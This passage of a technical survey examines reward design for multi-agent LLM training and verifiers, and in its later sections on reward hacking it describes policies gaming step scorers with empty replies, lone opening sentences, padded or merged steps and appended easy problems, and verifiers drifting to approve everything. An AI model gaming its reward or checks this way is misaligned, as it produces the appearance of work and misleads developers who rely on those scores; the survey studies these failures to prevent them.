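| One of three | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| All three | 0.00 | −2.00 |

A critic's reward is highest when it is right and all the generators are wrong, and lowest when it is wrong and all the generators are right. But the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer is 2 in every row, so the generators' accuracy is only a baseline and, like CCPO's solo results, does not change the average direction of training. The formula therefore does not fully support Pulici and colleagues' claim that the reward teaches critics to improve on the generators instead of reproducing a correct answer.

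The experiments fit this more modest reading. All the agents started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Untrained copies in the same roles averaged 39.9% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, and training raised this to 41.9%. When the critics were trained with GRPO's ordinary advantage instead, accuracy was 41.1%, and the 0.8-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Reducing the debate to a single round lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. Pulici and colleagues also report that their critics corrected the generators on 19.6% of questions, more than any other model they tested. However, the untrained critics did so on 18.5%, and they give no figure for critics trained with the ordinary advantage, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the new advantage.

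### Agents with different reward ranges

*Dr. MAS* normalises each agent's rewards separately, because a shared mean and standard deviation can inflate some agents' updates. Feng and colleagues show that this happens even when all agents receive the same team result, because some agents act only in certain attempts. In their search team, for example, a verifier agent calls the search agent only when it judges the evidence insufficient.

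Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all attempts, and μₖ and σₖ those over the attempts in which agent *k* acts, counted once for each action. Normalising with μ and σ multiplies the average squared size of the agent's updates by roughly

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed, and the search agent acts once in the failed attempt and once in a successful one. Then μ = 0.875, σ² = 0.109, μₖ = 0.5 and σₖ² = 0.25, so the factor is about 3.6. The search agent gets an advantage of −2.65 for the failure and only +0.38 for the success, so training pushes it strongly away from its actions in the failed attempt. If its advantages are computed with its own mean and standard deviation instead, they are −1 and +1.

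Separate normalisation adds almost no overhead, but it discards some information. An agent that acts only in failed attempts gets an advantage of 0 every time, even if it caused the failures.

Feng and colleagues report their gains as relative percentages. In mathematics, average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points in each of four settings. In search, three of the four settings improved by 1 to 2.4 points. In the fourth, which used a separate Qwen2.5-7B model for each agent, accuracy was 28.0% with ordinary GRPO and 43.8% with separate normalisation. The team of agents trained with ordinary GRPO had stopped calling its search agent. Excluding this setting would reduce the relative gain in search from 15.2% to about 5%. The collapse still shows that badly scaled updates can make a team stop using a useful agent, as well as slow its training.

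### Reruns compared with a judge's opinion

A judge such as MAPPA's coach estimates an agent's contribution from the record, without rerunning anything. The approaches differ in what they cost and in the errors they make:

| Source of credit | Extra work | Systematic error | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo attempt (CCPO) | One solo answer per attempt | Values the agent's presence, not the particular message | Large, since each comparison rests on two yes-or-no results |
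| Hidden report (SHARP) | One rerun per worker | Gives redundant workers nothing | Large, for the same reason |
| Replaced message (C3) | Several continuations per alternative, which also serve as training data | None, if the record is complete and the final score is right | Shrinks as continuations increase |
| Judge | One evaluation per action | Can favour or blame certain roles or tasks | Usually smaller |

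Repetition improves C3's estimates more than it improves a judge's scores. When Kwok and colleagues repeated a judge's evaluation 16 times, its accuracy rose by less than three points, so most of its errors were not random. C3's error keeps shrinking as continuations are added, but slowly. With two alternatives and a success rate of 50%, reducing the standard deviation from 0.35 to 0.1 would take 100 continuations instead of eight. A judge's score takes much less compute and may be good enough if the judge doesn't strongly favor one role. In long teams, where C3 could barely rank the first agent's messages, a judge's score may be the only practical signal, though there may also be little difference between those messages to detect.

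The credit computed from reruns also depends on the final score. Chen and colleagues point out that if a judge gave that score, it would add its own variance to the credit. The judge would also add its bias. If it accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, C3 will correctly identify the messages that lead to such answers and reward them.

When a team can repeat its work from a saved record, developers could combine the two approaches by having a judge score every message and rerunning a small sample. Chen and colleagues recommend such a check before using a credit signal to train a team. It could reveal, for instance, whether a judge consistently underrates the agent that reports other agents' mistakes. The comparison by Chen and colleagues tested a small prediction network, so it is still unknown how well a language model judge would agree with the reruns.

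## Training verifiers together with the agents they score

Most of the scorers described so far stay fixed while the agents learn. Park and colleagues, for example, trained MAPoRL's verifier separately from the agents. A fixed verifier tends to become less reliable as the solver improves, because the solver stops making the mistakes that the verifier learned to recognise, and the wrong solutions that remain are harder to tell from right ones. Training the solver on the verifier's scores also leads it to produce more of the wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

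*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tested how well a verifier trained to reject faulty bug fixes handled unfamiliar mistakes. The verifier rejected 91.0% of faulty fixes made with the kinds of edit used in its training, 84.0% of those made with other kinds, and 74.0% of genuine failed fixes by independent systems. As a solver improves, its mix of errors probably shifts in a similar way, but there is little direct evidence. *Checking the Checkers* notes that nearly all measurements of verifier error use a fixed set of answers, not the output of a policy during training.

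Retraining the verifier on its own labels doesn't produce a lasting improvement. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) trained an image generator in five rounds and updated the verifier between rounds on images that the verifier itself had labelled. The verifier's agreement with a panel of outside judges recovered briefly after each update and then fell again. Its peak correlation with the panel dropped from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds.

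A verifier that trains alongside the solver therefore needs a reward that depends on something other than its own verdicts. Developers have rewarded verifiers for giving verdicts that match a reference answer, for persuading a third agent, for reporting faults that another model confirms, or just for writing a score in the right format.

### MarsRL: a reward for the right verdict

The simplest way to reward a verifier is by the team's final result, but this can reward a bad check. For example, the verifier may report a nonexistent error in the solver's correct answer and still earn a reward because the corrector returns the right answer. Liu and colleagues designed MarsRL to prevent this. The shared reward also fails when the verifier finds a real error but loses reward because the corrector can't fix it.

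MarsRL compares each agent's output with the reference answer separately:

- The solver and the corrector get a positive reward if their own answer is right and a negative one if it is wrong.
- The verifier gets a positive reward for accepting a right answer or reporting an error in a wrong one, and a negative reward otherwise.

The verifier's reward depends only on its verdict. If the solver in the opening example miscounts the multiples but reaches the correct answer, 1,683, through a second mistake, a verifier that objects to the miscount loses reward. If the solver gives the incorrect answer 1,785, the verifier earns full reward for any objection, even one to a correct line.

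For each problem, the solver writes eight solutions. Each later agent takes two of the previous agent's outputs and writes eight responses to each. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the two: at random, one good and one bad, or adaptively. The adaptive method gives priority to wrong solutions for the verifier and correct error reports for the corrector. It gave the best results on AIME 2025, followed by the one-good, one-bad method. It also had the best accuracy and recall at detecting errors, so the verifier seems to have learned more than to object to everything, which it could have done after seeing mostly wrong solutions.

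One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, played all the roles. Liu and colleagues also paired the trained verifier and corrector with the untrained solver. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 32 attempts per problem:

| Solver | Verifier and corrector | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 86.5 | 64.9 |
| Untrained | Untrained | 85.6 | 63.3 |
| Untrained | Trained | 91.7 | 71.6 |
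| Trained | None | 91.1 | 70.2 |
| Trained | Trained | 93.3 | 73.8 |

Before training, checking and correcting lowered accuracy. After training, the full system scored 6.8 points higher on AIME 2025 than the untrained solver alone. How much of that gain is credited to each part depends on the order in which the trained parts are added. If the trained solver is added first, it contributes 4.6 points, and the trained verifier and corrector contribute the other 2.2. If the verifier and corrector are added first, they contribute 5.2 points and the solver contributes 1.6. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, gives 3.7 points to the verifier and corrector and 3.1 to the solver. The two contributions overlap because a better solver leaves fewer errors to correct.

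The solver also improved without practice at solving. When Liu and colleagues trained the model only on checking and correcting, its first answers on AIME 2025 were right 90.4% of the time, against 89.5% when they trained it only on solving. Training on checking and correcting also lengthened its solutions from about 19,000 to 28,000 tokens, while training on solving alone lengthened them to 23,000, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. They did not test whether the untrained solver would do as well if given as much computation as the full system, for instance by voting over more attempts.

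Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found a similar effect with shorter solutions. They trained three Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions:

| Model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
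|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training a model to judge produced about the same solving accuracy as training it to solve. Training to solve hardly changed the smallest model's judgement, made the 3B model's worse and improved only the 7B model's. Improving a system's solver therefore does not reliably improve its verifier, even when both are the same model.

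A solver can benefit from training with a verifier even when the verifier's own weights stay fixed. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a solver to revise its answers after criticism from a frozen verifier. The accuracy of the solver's first attempts, before any criticism, rose by about 30% in relative terms.

### V1: one model that writes and judges

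In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and to judge them in pairs. The model reads two solutions to the same problem and scores each from 1 to 10. Comparing solutions in pairs helps because models often overrate solutions they see in isolation. In one example, a model that judged 16 programs separately gave 12 of them full marks, although only four were correct.

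Let v be a solution's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the solution passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The model's reward for judging is the average, over the two solutions, of

- 1 − |v − y|, if |v − y| is at most 0.2
- 0, otherwise

If a correct program gets 0.9 and a wrong one 0.3, the reward is (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45.

Without the cut-off at 0.2, the model learned to score every solution at about 0.5, which always earns a reward of about 0.5. A verifier that can tell right from wrong 55% of the time would average only 0.55 by committing to 0 or 1, and random variation in the rewards can easily hide such a small gain. With the cut-off, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while a score of 0 or 1 still earns 0.55 on average. The rule does not teach the model to express doubt, since an extreme score is the best choice even for a verifier that is nearly guessing.

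The other failure can arise when the judge is trained on pairs in which both programs are wrong. Empty programs are the easiest to judge, and the judge receives the full reward for scoring both 0. Singh and colleagues warn that the generator may then start to produce empty or trivially wrong solutions. They therefore train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program, so it receives no reward for judging a batch of empty answers. The tokens of a solution are rewarded only for correctness, so the judge's reward must encourage empty answers indirectly, presumably through the weights that the two tasks share.

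Singh and colleagues gave every method eight responses per problem. The joint model used four for solutions and four for judgements, while the baseline used all eight for solutions. The joint model's first attempts were still better, by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench version 5, 2.7 on version 6 and 8.7 on CodeContests. The version 6 test has only 131 problems, so the gain there is three or four problems. The joint model also beat a version trained to score one solution at a time, by 6.5 to 7.3 points, when each chose among 16 solutions.

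They also trained a version whose judging examples were all collected from the starting model before training. It did worse on all three benchmarks than the version that judged its own current solutions. Both versions learned to judge and differed only in the age of the examples, so this is the most direct evidence here that a verifier benefits from training on the solver's current solutions.

Joint training has also collapsed in other ways. *CoVerRL* (2026) uses the majority answer as the training label instead of a stored answer. It reports that combining such labels with an existing multi-turn training method led the verifier to reject every solution, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. CoVerRL avoids this by giving the verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples. It also uses a different training algorithm, so the balance may not be the only reason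 it avoids the collapse.

A model that supplies its own reward can also drift towards approving its own responses. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) has a model mark its responses against a checklist, and every extra "yes" raises the reward. To counter the drift, it mixes examples with known labels into the verifier's training and penalises "yes" verdicts on items that fail. The labelled examples were not enough on their own, because the shared weights could still shift towards approving the model's current output.

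### CoMAS: opposed rewards without reference answers

In *CoMAS*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a team of agents without reference answers. The main experiment used four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with its own weights. One agent proposes a solution, one looks for mistakes in it, and one reads both and gives a score from 1 to 3. The program picks an agent at random for each job, so the scoring agent is sometimes the one that wrote the solution or the criticism.

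| Score | Meaning | Solver's reward | Evaluator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The solution is right and the criticism unfounded | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The criticism found minor flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | The criticism found a fatal mistake | 0 | 1 |

The solver's and evaluator's rewards always sum to one. When a solution is correct, the evaluator can therefore earn a reward only by convincing the scoring agent that the solution is faulty, whereas MarsRL would reward it for accepting the solution. The scoring agent gets 0 for a score in the right format and −1 for one that the program can't parse, so its reward is the same whether it accepts every criticism or none.

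The average percentages of correct answers over seven benchmarks in mathematics, code, science and general knowledge were:

| Use after training | Untrained | CoMAS |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| One agent, vote over several attempts | 56.9 | 58.9 |
| Debate between agents | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| AutoGen, a conversation between agents in set roles | 33.5 | 43.3 |

For one agent making one attempt, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 2.2 points. Xue and colleagues repeated this evaluation with five random seeds and found an average gain of 2.0 points. The improvement is therefore small but probably real for these trained agents, though the repeated evaluations do not measure how much results would vary across training runs.

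The largest gain in the main experiment was 19.8 points, on GSM8K in the AutoGen setting, where training raised accuracy from 52.6% to 72.4%. A single untrained agent already scored 84.0% on the same questions, so the AutoGen conversation was lowering the model's accuracy, and training recovered part of the loss. The 7B version of the model performed much better in AutoGen before training, and its average gain in that setting was only 1.6 points.

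#### Whether it prevents reward hacking

Xue and colleagues conclude that their reward design prevents reward hacking. Their best evidence comes from a version without the scoring agent, in which evaluators gave the verdicts and earned rewards for agreeing with one another. The agents learned to approve everything, and the average reward rose towards 1. Opposed rewards prevent this form of reward hacking, because the evaluator gets nothing when it approves.

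They also point out that the average reward in the full version stayed near 0.5. But the two rewards sum to one, so their average is 0.5 whatever scores the third agent gives, even if every solution receives a 3.

A comparison with reference answers is more informative. Xue and colleagues used such answers to check the rewards, though not to train the agents:

| Training step | Solutions that are right | Highly rewarded solutions that are right | Right solutions that got a high reward |
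|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4 | 39.5 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| 30 | 45.8 | 50.1 | 29.0 |

The second column is the baseline for the third, because a scorer that rewarded solutions at random would have the same figures in both. The scoring agents were barely better than random at the start and about four points better at the end. If the scored solutions were right as often as those in the validation set, the agents gave a high reward to 20% of the right solutions and 19% of the wrong ones at step 0, and to 29% of the right ones and 24% of the wrong ones at step 30.

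*Checking the Checkers* explains that if a scorer's errors do not depend on anything else in the response, they multiply the average training signal by the difference between two such rates. This factor is 1 for a perfect scorer. For CoMAS, the factor would rise from about 0.01 to 0.05.

Xue and colleagues take these results as proof that the agents improved because the rewards became more accurate, not because the agents hacked them. The rewards did become more accurate, so the agents had not learned to fool the scorer on a large scale within 30 steps. But it is doubtful that such a weak signal explains the gains. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. CoMAS started from a related Qwen model, and a run with random scores would show how much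 of its improvement depends on the scoring agent.

In the paper's sample discussion, for example, the agents had to find the length of a copper wire, which is about 5,002 cm. An answer of 5,000 scored 2, but a later answer of 4,840, based on a wrong cross-section, scored 3.

### SAGE: a critic for questions and plans

In Peng, Zhu and colleagues' *SAGE* (2026), one model plays four roles. A Challenger writes new problems with answer keys or tests, a Planner outlines a method, a Solver answers, and a Critic rates the problems and plans, which have no reference to compare against, from 1 to 10. A rule-based check determines whether the answers are correct. Training starts from 500 problems with known answers.

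The Critic's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, enter the other agents' rewards:

- Challenger: the average of the problem's rating, its difficulty and a format score, where difficulty is the Solver's failure rate
- Planner: half the plan's rating and half a format score
- Solver: 0.2 × the plan's rating + 0.6 × correctness + 0.2 × a format score

A new problem joins the training set only if its rating is at least 0.7. Below that, the Challenger gets no credit for difficulty, which keeps it from earning rewards with problems that are hard only because they make no sense. The Solver ignores plans rated below 0.3, and they add nothing to its reward.

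Like the scoring agent in CoMAS, the Critic earns its reward only for using the right format. This matters most for the Planner, whose reward does not depend on whether its plan led to a correct answer. The Solver is less affected because correctness makes up most of its reward.

That protection depends on a correct answer key. The Challenger supplies the key for a new problem, and the program checks whether it can read or run the key, not whether the key is correct. Suppose a problem has a rating of 0.8 and a perfect format score, and the Solver answers it correctly half the time. The Challenger's reward is (0.8 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or about 0.77. If the key is wrong and the Solver never matches it, the reward rises to about 0.93.

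Validation accuracy with Qwen2.5-3B peaked at 69.5% after 100 to 140 steps and fell to 61.6% by step 240, while the set of problems kept growing to more than 20,000. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model became too specialised in its own problems. Wrong answer keys could also have contributed. An audit of the generated problems would help separate the two explanations.

The main results come from around step 100. Over nine benchmarks, the average rose from 40.4% to 42.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 47.6% to 50.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 55.7% to 55.9% for Qwen3-4B. When the Critic was not trained, the 3B model averaged 40.4%, and nearly all of the drop from 42.0% was in code. The Critic's training rewards only format, so the comparison indicates that readable scores matter but doesn't show that the Critic became a better judge.

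### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the reported faults

Proofs have no final answer to compare with a stored one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore began with mathematicians, who scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts the score. Its initial reward was

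reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert's score|)

where format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. This has the same weakness as MarsRL's reward for verdicts. If a proof deserves 0.5, the verifier earns full reward for predicting 0.5, even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. An invented fault is worse than useless to an agent that tries to repair the proof.

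Shao and colleagues then had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. The new reward is

reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's rating

Because the terms are multiplied, an invented fault that the meta-verifier rates 0 makes the whole reward 0, even when the predicted score is right. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so expert ratings would be stronger evidence.

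The proof generator also has to judge its own work. It writes a proof and then an analysis in the verifier's format, and earns

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × analysis score)

The proof score comes from the verifier. The analysis score is the closeness of the generator's own score to the verifier's, multiplied by a meta-verification rating. If the format is right and that rating is 1, the rewards are:

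| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a fault pays better than hiding it, but repairing it pays best.

To keep the verifier from falling behind, Shao and colleagues trained it and the generator in turn, and used the generator's new proofs as training material for the next verifier. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts who labelled these proofs:

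1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, several meta-verifications vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough analyses that give the lowest score pass this vote, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. The program discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

The procedure assumes that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. It can't correct a fault that every analysis misses, so a proof with such a fault gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept similar proofs. The scores of the image verifier trained on its own labels diverged from those of outside judges, but here the labels also have to pass a check originally based on expert ratings. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

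The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Human experts also graded the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's grading. The model used a large search that started from 64 proofs per problem, analysed each 64 times and ran for up to 16 rounds of revision. There was no comparable run without the meta-verifier, so its contribution to these scores is unknown.

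### How much each method depends on reference answers

| Method | What the verifier's reward depends on | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| MarsRL | Whether its verdict matches the stored answer | An answer for every training problem |
| V1 | Whether its scores match the test results | Tests for every training problem |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert scores, later automatic labels, and the meta-verifier's rating | Scores for a sample of proofs and analyses |
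| SAGE | Format | 500 problems with answers or tests |
| CoMAS | Format | Problems only |

MarsRL and V1 can correct their verifiers at every update, but only on problems where a program could have scored the solver without a verifier. Their verifiers become useful later, on problems without stored answers. DeepSeekMath-V2 covers work that can't be scored against an answer key, but it requires expert labour. SAGE and CoMAS need the least human input, but neither has a reward that would correct a scorer that becomes less accurate.

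Agreement among a model's own answers can partly replace a reference answer. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains the verifier on questions where most attempts agree, since the majority answer is then usually right. Where agreement is low, the verifier chooses the answer to train on. Its choices on these low-agreement questions were up to about five points more accurate than the majority's, but at medium agreement they were no more accurate.

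This still fails when a model is consistently wrong. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which the accuracy of majority-vote rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the rewards kept rising. A few outside labels can prevent such a collapse. The paper cites another study in which labels for 20% of the problems were enough when the researchers chose which ones to label, but not when they picked them at random.

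## Reward hacking of step scores

A policy can exploit a scorer without intending to. If the scorer overrates a phrase or kind of step, the policy will sometimes produce it by chance, and training will make it more common. Such text may have been rare in the scorer's training data, but it can soon make up most of the text it scores.

Scoring every step gives the policy more chances to find such errors. If a scorer overrates one step in a hundred at random and each attempt has 20 steps, a group of eight attempts has an 80% chance of containing at least one overrated step. With the same error rate, a scorer that gives one number per attempt would overrate an attempt in only 8% of groups. A step score also depends less on whether the attempt makes progress, since a line that restates the question can count as correct even if no answer follows.

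An attempt from the training runs of Cheng and colleagues shows how summing step scores can teach a policy to stop solving problems. Its three planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and four of its six solution steps had negative scores. With the sum as the reward, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. Every solution step had a negative return, including two that the scorer had rated 0.90 and 0.70. Training on such returns makes planning steps more likely and solution steps less likely, and the policy learned to write plans without solutions. In other cases, policies wrote only one step or none.

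Reward hacking may not be visible in the reward itself. In one of Choudhury's runs in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 updates while its process reward kept rising. Choudhury also trained several scorers on different parts of the data to see whether they would reveal the problem, but their scores all rose together, probably because they had learned similar errors from similar games. Only a separate measure of success showed the decline. The same was true in MAPPA, where a coach with uneven standards gave rising scores to a team that was succeeding less often.

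### Elaborate errors and empty text

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on step scores alone. The problems came from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. They ran the experiment with two openly available PRMs. Skywork's 1.5B model estimates the chance of success after each line, so the reward was its score for the last line. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong line, so the reward was its lowest score for any line.

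| | Skywork scorer | Qwen scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 updates |
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | 3–4% at its peak | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy wrote | Elaborate but wrong reasoning | One sentence with no mathematics |

The paper's summary combines results from the two runs. It reports rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%, and it attributes 43% of the reward gain to style. The reward figure matches the Qwen run, while the 43% comes only from the Skywork run.

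With the Qwen scorer, the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and stopped. The sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score was perfect. The scores also depended little on the problem's content. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, deleting the question from the scorer's input lowered the average score by only 0.07.

A policy gains less from an opening sentence when the scorer estimates the chance of success, because the work has barely begun. The policy instead learned to write text that looked like a promising solution. The Skywork scorer may have been easy to fool this way. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted an unfounded assumption into ordinary solutions, the score from its 7B version fell by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for the Qwen scorer.

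To measure the effect of style, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording, so rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% may reflect features that survive rewording, such as the number of steps or the order of the argument. It is not evidence of better mathematics, since accuracy hardly changed.

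They did not reword the untrained policy's solutions for comparison, so some of the drop could come from rewording alone. That effect is probably small, because rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores of both 7B scorers by 0.02 or less on average. This also shows that a scorer whose scores barely change when ordinary text is reworded can still give higher scores to wording that only appears once a policy trains against it.

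The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a general model with 1.5 billion parameters can rarely solve an AIME problem and might have stayed near zero even with a perfect scorer. With 30 problems, an accuracy of 3–4% is about one correct answer. The experiment shows that the reward can approach its maximum without any gain in skill, but it can show little about whether skill declines, because the policy had almost none at the start.

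### How the reward formula shapes the exploit

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) started with a much stronger policy, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that already solved 79% of the problems in MATH-500. Their main scorer, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, explains and marks each step before it gives a verdict on the whole solution. A larger model checked each solution 16 times independently, and the majority votes became the scorer's training labels, so training it required no reference answers.

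They tried several ways to turn the scorer's output into a reward. Without safeguards, each one led the policy to an exploit that suited its formula:

| Reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| 0.4 × share of correct steps + 0.6 × final verdict | To split its work into many steps |
| Advantage from the final verdict, applied only to steps whose marks agree with it | To split its work into many steps |
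| +1 or −1 for each step, divided by the number of steps | To put everything in one step |
| Final verdict alone | To add an unrelated, easy problem |

Under the first formula, adding trivial steps raises the share of steps that are correct. One solution grew from 19 steps at update 80 to 39 at update 270. The later version had separate steps to state that 17 and 97 were numbers in base *b*. Both versions reached the right answer, so in this case the exploit only made the solution longer. But this formula gave the lowest test accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

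The second formula is meant to avoid penalizing correct steps in failed solutions or crediting wrong steps in successful ones. This requires the scorer to find the wrong steps, but it missed many of them in long solutions. As a result, nearly every step in an accepted solution kept its credit, and most steps in a rejected solution were not penalized. The number of steps kept growing throughout training.

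The normalisation in the third formula rewards merging everything into one step. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with ten steps and one with a single step. Each of the ten steps earns 0.1, while the single step earns 1. The average over all 11 steps is about 0.18, so the single step is 0.82 above average and each of the ten is 0.08 below. This part of the advantage, which has a weight of 0.2, therefore discourages a correct solution only because it has ten steps.

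The last pattern, which Rahman and colleagues call solution appending, targets the final verdict. In their example, the policy failed to work out how many minutes a walk takes. It then multiplied a small matrix by a number, twice, and the scorer gave the whole response full marks. The reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, and accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to near zero. Marking the steps before giving the verdict did not prevent this. A scorer trained to give only a final verdict also failed, but not until about update 400.

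A simple program stopped this exploit by giving each response a reward of 0 unless it had exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result, and nothing after the answer. Training on the final verdict was then stable, and the policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with reference answers. With 16 attempts per problem, the averages were 45.2% and 41.4%, so the lead does not depend on a few lucky answers. However, a format check only blocks exploits its developers have thought of.

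The step marks could still help the policy. On three of the benchmarks, the second formula reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. Rahman and colleagues presumably got this result with a penalty for extra steps, since the number of steps otherwise grew without limit.

### Supervised and unsupervised scorers

In ScalePRM, the exploit changed with the formula. Gadetsky and colleagues kept the formula fixed and changed the scorer. They compared their unsupervised PRM with a supervised one that used the same base model and the same solutions but learned from human labels. Both supplied rewards through Cheng and colleagues' formula, which approximates the minimum of the step scores. Each combination of policy and scorer had three runs of up to 532 updates:

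| Policy | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Empty replies before update 50 | No hacking seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty replies after several hundred updates | No hacking seen |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty replies from about update 30 | A single opening step from about update 100 |

The supervised PRM gave a score of about 0.65 to replies that contained little more than a line break. In some runs, the policy later switched to continuing the prompt's instructions, for example with advice on how to box an answer.

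Under the unsupervised PRM, the replies were at least sensible. For example, one problem gave two points on a parabola and asked for the constant *c* in its equation. The policy wrote that it would start by using the two points, then stopped, and the PRM gave the reply a score of 0.98.

This is close to what happened with the Qwen scorer in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. In both cases, the scorer judged whether steps were correct, and the reward was the lowest score or an approximation of it. Using the minimum removes the benefit of padding, but every added step risks lowering the reward, so a reply of one safe sentence is hard to outscore. Cheng and colleagues had seen single-step replies and adjusted their baseline to discourage them. Gadetsky and colleagues used the same code, but such replies still appeared.

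The two PRMs differed in both their labels and their training method. To find out which mattered, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by the ordinary supervised method on labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. With this PRM as the scorer, Qwen2.5-7B no longer wrote empty replies. It still exploited the reward, but by writing a full solution as one long step, and in the published example that solution was correct. This suggests that the labels matter more than the training method. However, the test covered only one policy and does not show why the human labels led to high scores for empty replies.

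Cheng and colleagues recommend adding a rule-based check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems. This did not reliably help in Gadetsky and colleagues' runs. All three policies still exploited the supervised PRM, and in one run the hacking began earlier than without the check. The check may have had too little weight. It gave a reward of 1 for a right answer on one problem in ten, or at most 0.1 on average, while the PRM could give an empty reply about 0.65 on every problem.

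An answer check can also fail. Cheng and colleagues describe training that collapsed within five updates after the check accepted long, highly repetitive responses as correct.

### Tying step scores to the final result

One repair is to train the step scores so that together they predict whether the final answer will be right. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call this conditional reward modelling. (They are a different team from the one behind AgentV-RL.) Their scorer estimates h(t), the probability that the work goes irreparably wrong at step *t*, given that it had not done so before. The reward for the step is

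rₜ = log(1 − h(t))

The probability of a right final answer is the product of the factors 1 − h(t), so its logarithm is the sum of the rewards. Suppose the solver from the opening example writes three lines with h = 0.05, 0.6 and 0.1. The rewards are −0.05, −0.92 and −0.11, and the estimated chance of a right answer is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 34%. The second line, which contains the miscount, receives most of the penalty.

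The scorer is trained on whether each solution ended in the right answer and, for failed solutions, where the first error occurred. Because no reward can be above 0, adding steps can't raise the total.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over all six, and the result for AIME 2024 separately:

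| Reward | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step scorer | 36.9 | 10.0 |
| Scorer trained to rank steps | 36.6 | 13.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues' minimum | 42.2 | 26.6 |
| Conditional scorer | 48.5 | 43.3 |
| Reference answers | 43.7 | 30.0 |
| Conditional scorer and reference answers | 49.7 | 33.3 |

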